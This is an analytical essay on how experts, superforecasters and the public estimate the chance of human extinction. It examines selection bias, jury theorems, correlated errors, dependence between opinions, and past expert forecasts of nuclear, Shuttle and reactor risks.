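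For the near future, the college graduates in the tournament's companion survey were less worried than its AI experts, but the German public was more worried than German academics. The answer formats differ, and respondents can't give an estimate as small as one in a million on a six-step scale. Who counted as an expert also differed greatly between the two surveys.

### Who counts as an expert

There is no register of experts on human extinction, so researchers can't sample them at random. They find experts through networks, conferences and open invitations, and each method brings in a particular kind of person.

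The tournament drew heavily from the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good and treats extinction risk as one of its main priorities. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament report that a reader quoted in a comment on the institute's announcement. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who joined such an unusual project were probably more open than their colleagues to unusual conclusions. To check this, he proposed recruiting academics from unrelated fields willing to give the same amount of time.

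Groups with a larger share of people who work on extinction risk tend to give higher median estimates of it. At the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on these risks, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for extinction by 2100, about four times the tournament experts' 6%. Part of the reason could be that fear of a catastrophe leads people to study it. Clancy argues this about the tournament, reasoning that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes in general have more reason than others to learn about them and can end up as domain experts.

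Low response rates create a similar problem even when researchers start from a neutral list. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 conference authors and offered a $50 gift card, and 1.5% took part. Suppose 800 of the 8,000 were deeply worried about AI. If 6% of them and 1% of the other 7,200 responded, the sample would contain 48 deeply worried experts and 72 others. Deeply worried experts would make up 40% of the sample but only 10% of the full list. The bias could equally run the other way if people who find the topic silly are keener to respond. With so few replies, researchers can't tell which happened.

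Brauner and colleagues invited their own academic contacts and authors and speakers from AI venues, and asked everyone to pass the invitation on. Of about 450 people contacted, 139 started the survey, a much higher response rate. But 77 of the final 119 lived in Germany, and 11 reported only basic knowledge of AI. Even an expert in using computer vision to recognise tumours may know very little about how a society could lose control of a machine.

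Selection can also make estimates too low. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone have a good reason not to build it, so those who remain in the field may be unusually relaxed about the danger. Selection also can't fully explain the 5% figure. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers from the field in general rather than from circles that worry about extinction, and their median for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was also 5%.

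### Whether knowledge causes the concern

One reply to the selection argument is that experts worry because they know more. An interest in danger may have led some people to study volcanoes, but that interest doesn't make their conclusions about volcanoes wrong.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some support for this reply. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, about what they knew and thought of AI safety. Many knew little about it. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The participants least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, which concerns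 how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

However, the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Field also measured agreement with statements, and someone who agrees that researchers should worry about catastrophe could put its probability at 1% or 30%.

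It is also unclear whether familiarity with AI safety raises concern or results from it. People who already fear AI have a reason to read about AI safety, and those who think the fear is absurd may never learn the field's vocabulary. The safety researchers in the sample, around ten people at most, rejected the claim that the risks are overstated much more strongly than academics did. Most of them came through a single fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. A few people who chose to work on the problem, and learned its terms in the process, could produce a good part of the correlation. By contrast, the most concerned participants knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts.

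Field's survey included a small experiment that randomly assigned participants one of four short readings and asked for their opinions before and after. Three of the readings warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no clear effect of the readings. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so each reading had a little over 20 readers. Reading an extract for a few minutes is also a poor test of how years of study would change someone's opinions.

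### Four months of argument

In the tournament, which was a longer test, Karger and colleagues found that neither group persuaded the other much. If knowledge of the hazards causes concern, superforecasters should have become more worried after spending months reading the experts' arguments. The superforecasters' objections should have made the experts less worried if their concern came mainly from having heard only one side.

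This result is odd if the participants are ideal reasoners who treat an informed opponent's disagreement as evidence. Karger and colleagues think it makes more sense if people mostly look for evidence that confirms their existing beliefs, and do so more freely when they can't soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

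The explanation applies to a stubborn superforecaster as well as a stubborn expert, although the evidence for it comes from the people most worried about AI. Extreme long-range forecasts could also have other causes. Someone who believes that AI will be harmless until it becomes far more capable, and then very dangerous, should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later.

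Some participants blamed the format. One, commenting under the institute's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on an initial forecast about pandemics. Feedback from teammates usually took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten most of the details. His teammates were mostly anonymous usernames, and he found many of their notes hasty and hard to follow. Another participant had never known a written comment thread to change minds the way conversation does, and wanted calls in which people could question each other's assumptions. A third suspected that strong team identities had made both camps more stubborn. The tournament shows that months of written debate left the disagreement in place, but a better kind of debate might still reduce it.

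Participants who were good at predicting one another's forecasts, the skill that reciprocal scoring rewards, gave lower estimates of extinction. Clancy reports that among superforecasters, the best fifth at predicting others put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4% and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The best predictors in the two groups differed by less than a factor of three, so estimates varied more with skill at predicting others than with whether a participant was an expert or a superforecaster.

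Clancy takes this as a reason to trust the lower estimates, because people who can predict their opponents' answers probably understand their arguments. But the result could also come from people's tendency to assume that others think as they do. Most participants gave fairly low estimates. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and assumes others agree will therefore predict their answers well without understanding their arguments, while someone who puts it at 40% and assumes the same will predict them badly.

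### People who rate every hazard high

The institute found that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. That might be reasonable. Clancy points out that progress in AI could make it easier to design and produce biological weapons, so a person who expects very capable AI soon should also worry more about engineered pandemics. Someone who thinks governments are bad at cooperating has a reason to give higher estimates for both nuclear and biological risks.

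Clancy compared how participants who were more and less worried about AI judged the risk of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, solar flares and supervolcanoes. The third most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that such a disaster would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Worry about AI is no reason to think a natural disaster 14 times as likely, so the gap suggests that some people are simply more pessimistic than others, whatever the hazard.

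Grilo's figures support the same conclusion. For natural causes of extinction other than disease, the 95th-percentile estimate was about 66,500 times the 5th-percentile one, compared with about 5,800 times for nuclear war. If disagreement came mainly from missing evidence, one would expect the forecasters to agree more closely about the natural hazards, because scientists have good records of past impacts and eruptions but none of a full nuclear war. Temperament may explain part of the disagreement. Habits with numbers may too, because a person who never gives an estimate below 0.1% will appear pessimistic about every remote danger on the list.

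A shared cause could still explain some of the link with natural disasters. The number of deaths after a large asteroid impact depends on food stocks, trade and whether governments keep working. A participant who thinks modern civilisation is fragile should therefore expect more deaths from both an eruption and a cyberattack. To distinguish this view from general pessimism, researchers could ask separately how often such events occur and how many people would die in them. General pessimists would give high answers to both, but people who worry about fragility would give high answers only to the second.

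Even if a general outlook drives the estimates, the correlation doesn't show whether pessimists overestimate the risk or optimists underestimate it. Clancy thinks overestimation is more likely. Besides his argument that pessimists become experts, he notes that superforecasters get regular feedback, which should correct excessive optimism, while experts may never get any on their pessimism. He puts the chance that the superforecasters are right at about three in four. However, feedback on ordinary questions may not correct optimism about events that have never happened. Forecasters who assume that nothing extraordinary will happen this year will usually score well, even if a catastrophe comes the next year.

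## Whether agreement counts as independent confirmation

The experts' median of 6% is close to the public's 5%, even though the members of each group disagree. If the two groups had worked out the risk separately, their agreement would be a good reason to trust the figure. If one group took its answer from the other, or both took theirs from the same source, the second answer would add little. The medians would be similar in all of these cases, so how much their similarity supports a 5% estimate depends on how each group reached its answer.

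### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a crowd is a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a jury that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that each juror votes correctly with the same probability p, that p is greater than 1/2, and that the votes are independent of one another given the truth. Under these assumptions, a larger jury is more likely to choose correctly (counting only odd numbers of jurors, to avoid ties), and its chance of being correct approaches 1 as it grows. If p is 0.6, for example, a majority of 101 jurors is right about 98% of the time.

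The theorem needs a yes-or-no question, such as whether the best evidence supports an extinction risk above 1.7%, the bottom of the band around 5% that counts as roughly right. Judging by the medians, most experts and most members of the public would vote yes, and most superforecasters would vote no. If everyone met Condorcet's conditions and had a 60% chance of voting correctly, a majority of several hundred members of the public would almost certainly be right, and a majority of 89 superforecasters would be right about 97% of the time. The two majorities can't both be right, so at least one of the groups probably fails the conditions. Its members may each have less than a 50% chance of voting correctly, in which case the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong, or their votes may not be independent.

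Competent jurors will usually agree, because the truth influences all of their votes, and this kind of correlation is harmless. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) illustrates the harmful kind with the weather. Suppose sunshine makes jurors think better of a defendant. Someone who already knows the defendant is innocent can still infer from the first juror's vote to acquit that the sun is probably shining and that the second juror will probably acquit too. The votes are dependent even though no juror has influenced another.

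Other common causes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) include shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and distractions such as noise. People who answer an online survey alone can therefore make the same mistake as an expert they have never heard of. Coleman and colleagues ran their first American survey in July 2022, while the forecasting tournament was under way. Russia had invaded Ukraine a few months earlier and the COVID-19 pandemic wasn't over, which may have made participants in both more pessimistic about the century.

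### When everyone has seen the same evidence

Jurors in a courtroom hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) adds this shared evidence to Condorcet's model. The truth influences the evidence, and the evidence influences each juror, who has no other access to the truth. For any body of evidence there is an ideal verdict, the one a perfect reasoner would reach from it, and each juror has a better than even chance of matching that verdict. The votes are independent given the evidence, rather than given the truth as in Condorcet's model.

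The ideal verdict can still be wrong. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, and the jurors can't see how it could have got there unless that person was present. In another, an observer who knows that the defendant is guilty sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit. The observer should conclude that the evidence is misleading and that the eleventh juror will probably acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the first ten votes would not help predict the eleventh.

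Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal verdict. Its chance of being correct therefore approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Say the evidence misleads 20% of the time and each juror has a 60% chance of reading it ideally. A single juror is then correct with probability

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56,

where the second term covers jurors who misread misleading evidence and end up right by accident. A majority of 101 jurors is correct about 79% of the time. Adding millions more brings this closer to 80%, but never above it.

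Even a unanimous vote can't remove the doubt. Let q be the probability of guilt before the trial, and let the evidence mislead 20% of the time whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. After a unanimous guilty vote from a very large jury, the probability of guilt is

1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q) × (0.2/0.8)).

This comes to 80% if q is 50%, but only 31% if q is 10%. A court that required 95% certainty could not convict in either case, no matter how many jurors agreed.

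Experts and the public share some of their most important evidence about extinction. They all know that humanity has survived so far, that nuclear weapons exist, and that no engineered virus or AI system has yet killed a large share of humanity. Surveying more people helps cancel out individual misreadings of this evidence, but it can't correct for anything misleading in the evidence itself. The estimates could be too low if a long record of survival has made people too relaxed about new technologies, or too high if a year of alarming headlines has made them too afraid.

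The ceiling would matter less if accuracy meant closeness to the probability that the best available evidence supports. The ideal verdict would then be correct by definition, and a large enough group of competent people would find it if they had that evidence. Most survey participants have probably seen only a small, unrepresentative part of it, such as news stories about the most frightening possibilities. Even if they interpreted that part perfectly, their estimates could be far from what the full evidence supports.

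The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that people who share their sources before voting each draw on more sources, but also end up drawing on the same ones. Likewise, once the tournament's participants had read one another's arguments, their forecasts drew on more information but were less independent.

### How much a second group's agreement adds

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student who cheats on a logic exam by looking at the answers of three equally able classmates. Anna wrote one answer, and Beth and Chad both wrote the opposite. The student has good reason to side with Beth and Chad, unless he saw Chad copy from Beth.

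The same reasoning applies to two groups judging extinction risk, and it's possible to put numbers on it. Suppose the risk is either high or low, with even odds. A group that judges for itself answers "high" with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.3 if it is low. If one group answers "high", the probability that the risk really is high becomes

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73%.

If a second group independently gives the same answer, it becomes

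0.8² / (0.8² + 0.3²) ≈ 88%.

Now let the second group copy the first 90% of the time and judge for itself the other 10%. Once the first group has answered "high", the second does so with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if the risk is high, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93 if it is low. These two probabilities are so similar that the second answer is hardly informative, and the result is

(0.8 × 0.98) / (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.93) ≈ 74%.

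The second group's agreement adds 15 percentage points if it is independent, but only about one if it mostly copies.

The copying doesn't count against the shared answer, since its probability never falls below the original 73%. If the public took its estimate from the experts, we should judge the experts' estimate on its merits, and the copying gives us no reason to lower it. Likewise, if both groups put the risk below 15% and one copied the other, their agreement is only weak evidence that the risk isn't higher.

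A second group's disagreement counts as independent evidence even if that group usually copies the first. If the first group answers "high" and the second answers "low", the second can't have copied this time, so the probability that the risk is high falls to 43%, as it would if the groups were fully independent. This is a reason to take the superforecasters' 1% estimate seriously, because they had months to adopt the experts' view and didn't, although they may simply have been stubborn.

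People's opinions can also be dependent when nobody has copied anyone. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn judges a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people judge it from the way the chicken struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn thinks the chicken is female and the millions think it is male, an onlooker should consider female and male equally likely, because the millions have all used the same method on the same bird. Barnett argues that two people's shared opinion is no stronger evidence than either person's alone if an observer could have predicted with certainty that they would agree.

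Many people may arrive at 5% by translating "very unlikely" into a small round percentage. A thousand such answers would reflect a single rule of thumb, and nobody knows how reliable it is. No one has measured the equivalents of the 0.8 and 0.3 for experts or the public either. If members of the public would answer 5% whatever the true risk, their agreement with the experts would add no evidence, even if no one had influenced them.

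### Errors that a larger sample cannot remove

A similar problem arises when people give numbers rather than yes-or-no answers. Let each person's estimate be the accurate figure plus an error. The errors average zero and have variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of the error in the average of n estimates is then

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

The formula follows from the variance of the sum of the n errors. The variances of the individual errors contribute nσ², and the covariances between different people's errors contribute n(n − 1)rσ². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average.

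As the sample grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks toward zero but r stays the same. With a correlation of 0.5 and a thousand respondents, the expression in brackets is 0.5005. Its square root is about 0.71, so the average's error is typically about 71% of one person's. With ten respondents, it would be about 74%. The average of the thousand answers is about as accurate as the average of two answers whose errors are independent. If all thousand errors were independent, the average's error would typically be about 3% of one person's.

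Estimates of extinction risk differ by factors of thousands, so it makes sense to measure errors as ratios. If each person is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and the correlation between people's errors is 0.5, the geometric mean of a thousand estimates is still typically wrong by a factor of about five. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this mean will be off by more than a factor of three about half the time. An error that everyone shares shifts the median too.

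A survey's margin of error doesn't capture an error that all respondents share, because researchers calculate the margin from differences between respondents, and a shared error creates none. If the errors of a thousand respondents had a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of their average would be about 71% of one person's, but the usual calculation would put it at about 2%. Researchers can't measure the correlation directly, because they would need to know the true figure for the risk. Asking the same people about more hazards helps only partly, since people who give high estimates for one hazard tend to give high estimates for others.

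### How ideas could spread between experts and the public

The most obvious route from experts to the public is the news. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Two months later, as Kestin and Soares note, a YouGov poll put the same sentence to 1,001 US voters, and 70% agreed. It's hard to treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because the experts had written the sentence. But people don't automatically endorse whatever experts sign. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the statement.

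Recent expert statements can't fully explain the public's 5%, because the figure predates them. The American median was already 5% in 2018, two years before Ord's *The Precipice* and four years before the tournament. It was still 5% in July 2022 and March 2024, although ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement had drawn far more attention to the danger of AI between those dates. If the public had been following expert alarm closely, the median would probably have risen. However, the samples are small, and because 5% is a popular round answer, the median could stay there despite a modest change in opinion.

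Fiction is an older influence that experts and the public share. Both grew up with stories about nuclear war, asteroids, plagues and rebellious machines. These stories may have raised their estimates by making the dangers easier to picture. They could also have lowered them, because a hero often prevents the disaster or survivors start again. An expert who first became interested in extinction through a novel may share some of the public's assumptions even if neither learned them from the other.

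Experts also read one another. If some of the people behind the seven estimates in the tournament's AI briefing material had influenced others, a reader who treated those estimates as separate judgments would have counted the same opinion more than once. Goldman (2001) makes the same point about rumours in *Experts*. If three more people accept a rumour uncritically and repeat it, they add nothing to the credibility of the first person who told it.

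The Harvard event in March 2026 is a rare case in which researchers measured people's estimates before and after they heard an expert's argument. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin then questioned him for 35, partly by raising objections, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions. Participants chose among seven ranges both times, and their median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using midpoints. The median exaggerates the change because it could only stay in its range or jump to another one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants didn't change their answer.

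People who knew less about the subject changed their answers more often. Among the 15 who had previously heard a little about the arguments, 60% gave a higher answer after the event and none gave a lower one. Among the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher answer and two gave a lower one. Familiarity did not correlate significantly with estimates of the risk before the event, but afterwards the less familiar participants tended to give higher estimates. Much of the general public knows little about extinction risk, so a single persuasive source could push many people's estimates in the same direction.

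The study can't show how often this happens. The audience was self-selected, and its first estimates were already about ten times the usual public median. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk or no talk. The two researchers were also the speaker and the moderator, and participants gave their second answers right after the event, when they may have felt pressure to agree. The researchers didn't test whether the change lasted. Good arguments can also move a whole audience, so it's unclear whether the new estimates were more accurate than the old ones.

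### Conditions for a consensus based on knowledge

Scientists often rely on one another's results, and nobody dismisses their agreement for that reason alone. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller therefore asks for less than full independence. He argues that we can trust a consensus when shared knowledge explains it better than luck, a common bias or a wish to present a united front. Leading American geneticists presented such a front in 1956, when they signed a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty. Miller's three conditions for trusting a consensus are shared standards, varied lines of evidence that seem to agree, and social diversity, all of which are matters of degree.

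To share standards, people must mean the same thing by their terms and judge evidence the same way. Steve Fuller, a critic whom Miller discusses, thinks they must also understand the concepts involved the same way. Miller replies that physicists disagree deeply about what quantum mechanics describes, yet their shared mathematics is enough for a real consensus on its predictions. The experts and the public probably don't meet even Miller's weaker requirement. Both groups answered in percentages, but the college graduates gave vastly different answers when the institute asked for odds, and they expected extinction thousands of years earlier than the experts did. Fuller's standard example of an accidental consensus is agreement among randomly chosen survey respondents, who may each have understood the question differently.

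The demand for varied evidence grew out of a dispute over how likely different biases are to produce the same belief. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argued that this is unlikely, so knowledge is the best explanation when a large and varied group agrees without coercion. Miller replies that separate influences can favour the same error, as they did with stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors wrongly agreed that excess acid caused ulcers. An eminent scientist seemed to have refuted the theory that bacteria were responsible, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.

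Miller also points out that near-agreement takes less coincidence than complete agreement. If each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, there is only a 0.6% chance that all of them accept it, but about a 99% chance that at least 90 do.

Miller asks only that the lines of evidence appear to agree, because scientists have no single correct method for weighing different kinds of evidence. For some hazards, experts may have separate methods that give similar answers. It's much harder to identify even one method behind the public's estimate, because the institute didn't collect the college graduates' reasons. Their 5% estimate therefore can't count as another line of evidence unless it turns out to rest on more than a general impression.

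Miller illustrates the need for diversity with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Several kinds of study support it, but then we learn that tobacco companies funded them all. To trust such a consensus, we would want researchers with other sources of funding to share it. In a later review, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller discusses Jacob Stegenga's objection that diversity is only a means to including all the evidence and assessing it rigorously, and that too much diversity can make assessment less rigorous. Another objection is that science produced good theories for centuries while excluding most women. Miller replies that some of those theories were less secure than they seemed, because researchers with different backgrounds might have thought of alternatives.

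The strongest reason to count agreement between experts and the public as independent confirmation is the diversity of the people surveyed. Many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism, but the public samples included people in America and China with no obvious professional stake in the subject. However, diversity removes only the biases that differ between groups. If people everywhere overestimate tiny probabilities, or can't imagine a disaster unlike any in history, surveying a more varied sample won't correct the error.

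The review also describes a criticism from Luca Gasparri, who distinguishes signs of a trustworthy consensus from an account of how a community forms one. Miller's conditions are signs, so they don't explain how people decide whom to believe. We would need to know that to tell whether the public's estimate comes from the experts.

### When the public relies on experts

Miller accepts that a consensus can fail his conditions and still be correct. A patient who takes a doctor's word for a diagnosis is right whenever the doctor is. Similarly, if experts on extinction are competent and the public simply adopts their figure, the public will be as accurate as they are, but its agreement won't independently confirm the figure.

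Goldman makes this precise with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru accepts a claim, a follower is certain to accept it too, whether it is true or false. The likelihood ratio for the follower's agreement is therefore 1, and an observer should not become more confident after hearing it, even though the follower is as reliable as the guru. *When experts disagree* (2006) disputes the general principle that dependent opinions add nothing, and argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption.

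Most people aren't blind followers, however. Barnett discusses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's argument that someone who relies on another person can still add support by checking the answer or checking that the source is trustworthy. If Chad copies Beth because he knows she is good at logic, his answer is some evidence that she is reliable. Barnett agrees that this gives Chad's answer some weight, and suggests we could treat it as partly independent.

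Members of the public can rarely check an expert's model of an engineered pandemic, but they may be able to judge whether the expert is trustworthy. Goldman suggests that a novice can examine things such as how well experts answer one another's objections, what other experts think of them, their interests and biases, and how often they have been right before. If survey participants had done this before adopting the experts' estimate, their agreement would be modest evidence that the experts deserve trust, but none of the surveys shows that they did.

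They would also have to decide whether to follow the tournament's experts, the superforecasters or someone else. Relying on the wrong people can make an estimate too low as easily as too high, so it matters which of them have been right about risks whose outcomes are known.

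## How both groups have done on risks that can be scored

Governments count deaths from lightning, diabetes and car accidents every year, so we can check estimates of these risks, unlike forecasts of human extinction. Psychologists have long used these counts to test how well people judge risks. In the best-known test, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked Americans about 41 causes of death, from vitamin poisoning to heart disease.

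### What people know about causes of death

In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters judged which cause of death in each of 106 pairs was more common, and how many times more common it was. The researchers considered the League members typical of the best-informed local citizens. Both groups usually chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some big mistakes. Stroke killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke as the more common cause.

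In another experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told 40 of them that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows the geometric mean of each group's answers for some of the causes.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate by group told about car accidents | Estimate by group told about electrocution |
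|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Both groups overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. The group told about car accidents switched from overestimating to underestimating at about 800 deaths a year, and the other group at about 250. Participants still had a good idea of which causes were more common. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between average estimates and actual deaths was about 0.9 in both groups. Like the college graduates who estimated extinction risks, they were better at comparing dangers than at estimating their size.

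The reference figures also acted as anchors. The group that heard the larger number gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. In a separate experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues warned participants about the biases and told them to avoid them, but the warning didn't help.

The curves that the researchers fitted to the answers imply that people would greatly overestimate deaths from a very rare cause. For a cause that kills one American a year, the group told about car accidents would estimate about 190 deaths, and the other group about 40. We can't conclude from these curves that the public's 5% estimate for extinction is far too high, because they describe familiar causes of death and, for the rarest ones, depend heavily on the reference figure people were given. They would also imply an overestimate only if extinction really is very unlikely, which is the point in dispute.

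### Bias or uncertainty

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, argue that much of this pattern may come from regression to the mean. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, extreme values of one tend to go with less extreme values of the other. Suppose people's estimates and the actual death counts are equally spread out on a logarithmic scale and have a correlation of 0.8. On average, a cause 100 times rarer than the typical one will then get an estimate about 40 times below the typical estimate (100^0.8 ≈ 40), so people will seem to overestimate rare causes. But a cause that people think is 100 times rarer than the typical one will, on average, be only about 40 times rarer, so the same people will seem to underestimate the causes they think are rare.

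Hertwig and colleagues found both patterns in the answers of 45 people in Germany who estimated deaths from the same list of causes. People seemed to overestimate deaths from rare causes when the researchers predicted the estimates from the actual figures, and to underestimate them when the researchers predicted the actual figures from the estimates.

This doesn't remove the errors in the table. If people were as likely to guess too high as too low, their errors would mostly cancel out in an average of dozens of answers. Yet both groups' average estimates for stroke were less than a tenth of the actual figure. The participants probably shifted their uncertain guesses toward a middling number, or avoided very large numbers. Hertwig and colleagues point out that shifting guesses toward the middle can be sensible. For someone who knows only that botulism sometimes kills people, the toll of a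 typical cause of death is a reasonable guess.

A sensible guess can still be wrong by a factor of 100, so this dispute matters more for judging how people reason than how accurate their estimates are. People who estimate the chance of extinction by starting from disasters they have heard of will guess too high if extinction is much less likely than those disasters, and too low if it is more likely.

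People might be somewhat better at judging dangers they face themselves. *Estimates of Own Lethal Risks and Anchoring Effects* compares people's estimates of lethal risks for their own age group with their estimates for the whole population. The estimates for their own age group agreed more closely with one another and ranked the risks more accurately, but the biases were similar.

Another popular explanation is that news coverage makes people overestimate dramatic dangers. Lichtenstein and colleagues noticed that participants tended to overestimate sensational causes of death such as homicide and tornadoes, which newspapers also covered heavily. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed their data together with later data from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries, the media overreported dramatic causes relative to the deaths they caused, but only the original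 American participants overestimated dramatic causes more than undramatic ones. Across the three datasets, the evidence favoured no difference between the two kinds of cause by about seven to one.

The number of deaths people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did. Pachur suggests that people discount what they see in the media when they have a better sample. Nobody has such a sample for extinction, so his results don't show that news and fiction have little effect on estimates of that risk.

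### Whether experts judge better

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than the public, or even that they judge them differently. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts differed from the public in social and demographic characteristics that correlate with judgments of risk. If most of the experts were men and most of the public were women, for example, a difference between the groups might be due to gender rather than expertise.

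This lack of evidence doesn't show that the two groups are equally good. According to *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002), only one earlier study had checked both groups' estimates of the size of risks against actual death rates. Its 15 experts, who came from a mixture of fields, were closer to the true figures than the public.

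Wright and colleagues ran a second test with insurance underwriters and university students. The underwriters were slightly more accurate on several measures. Both groups overestimated the chance of dying from various conditions, perhaps partly because estimates of probabilities near zero have more room to err upward than downward. Both also underestimated how much more likely one cause of death was than another, though they ranked the causes well. Underwriters assess risks for a living and can consult good statistics on how people die. Since their advantage over students was still small, there is little reason to assume that specialists in extinction, who have no such statistics, judge the size of the risk correctly.

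### Experts who were too worried, and experts who weren't worried enough

In 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation. On average, they gave about a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. They gave about 33% for a major biological attack and about 40% for a major radiological attack, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. None of these had happened by 2015. (A sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, but that was a chemical attack.)

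The survey is a well-known example of expert alarm, but the evidence against the experts is weaker than it looks. If the three risks were independent, the chance that none of the attacks would happen was

0.71 × 0.67 × 0.60 ≈ 0.29.

An outcome with a 29% chance isn't very surprising. A forecaster who gave each attack a 5% chance would have put the chance of seeing none at 86%, so the outcome favours that forecaster by about three to one. Fear of such attacks may also have helped prevent them. Lugar himself had co-sponsored the American programme to secure weapons and nuclear material in the former Soviet Union.

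The evidence that NASA's managers were too confident about the Space Shuttle is much stronger. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the breakup of the shuttle Challenger. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the very low ones. The shuttles made 135 flights before they retired in 2011, and two of those flights, Challenger's in 1986 and Columbia's in 2003, killed everyone on board.

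The chance of at least two losses in 135 flights was about one in a million on the managers' figure and 39% on the engineers'. Feynman collected his estimates after Challenger, so hindsight may have made the engineers look better than they were. But the 110 later flights, which included one loss, provide a fair test of both figures. The chance of at least one loss in those flights was about 0.1% on the managers' figure and 67% on the engineers'.

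The managers and the engineers were both experts on the shuttle. Feynman thought the managers might have exaggerated its reliability to keep government funding, or might have sincerely believed their figure. People who raise money to prevent a danger, by contrast, have an incentive to exaggerate it.

The record of nuclear engineers is less clear-cut. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By 2011, the world's power reactors had operated for a total of about 14,500 years, so the estimate implied about 0.7 such accidents. There had been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in which five reactor cores melted. If the estimate had been right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%.

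However, the study analysed two American reactors, and Chernobyl's design was very different. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents, and if the study's estimate was right, the chance of at least two was roughly 16%. The estimate was probably too low for the world as a whole, but the evidence that it was too low for the reactors it covered is fairly weak.

Neither error shows whether experts usually overestimate or underestimate risk. People remember the shuttle managers because two shuttles were lost, but few people write about an official who put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000 and never saw a failure. A fair comparison needs forecasts collected before anyone knows the outcomes.

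### The tournament's first results

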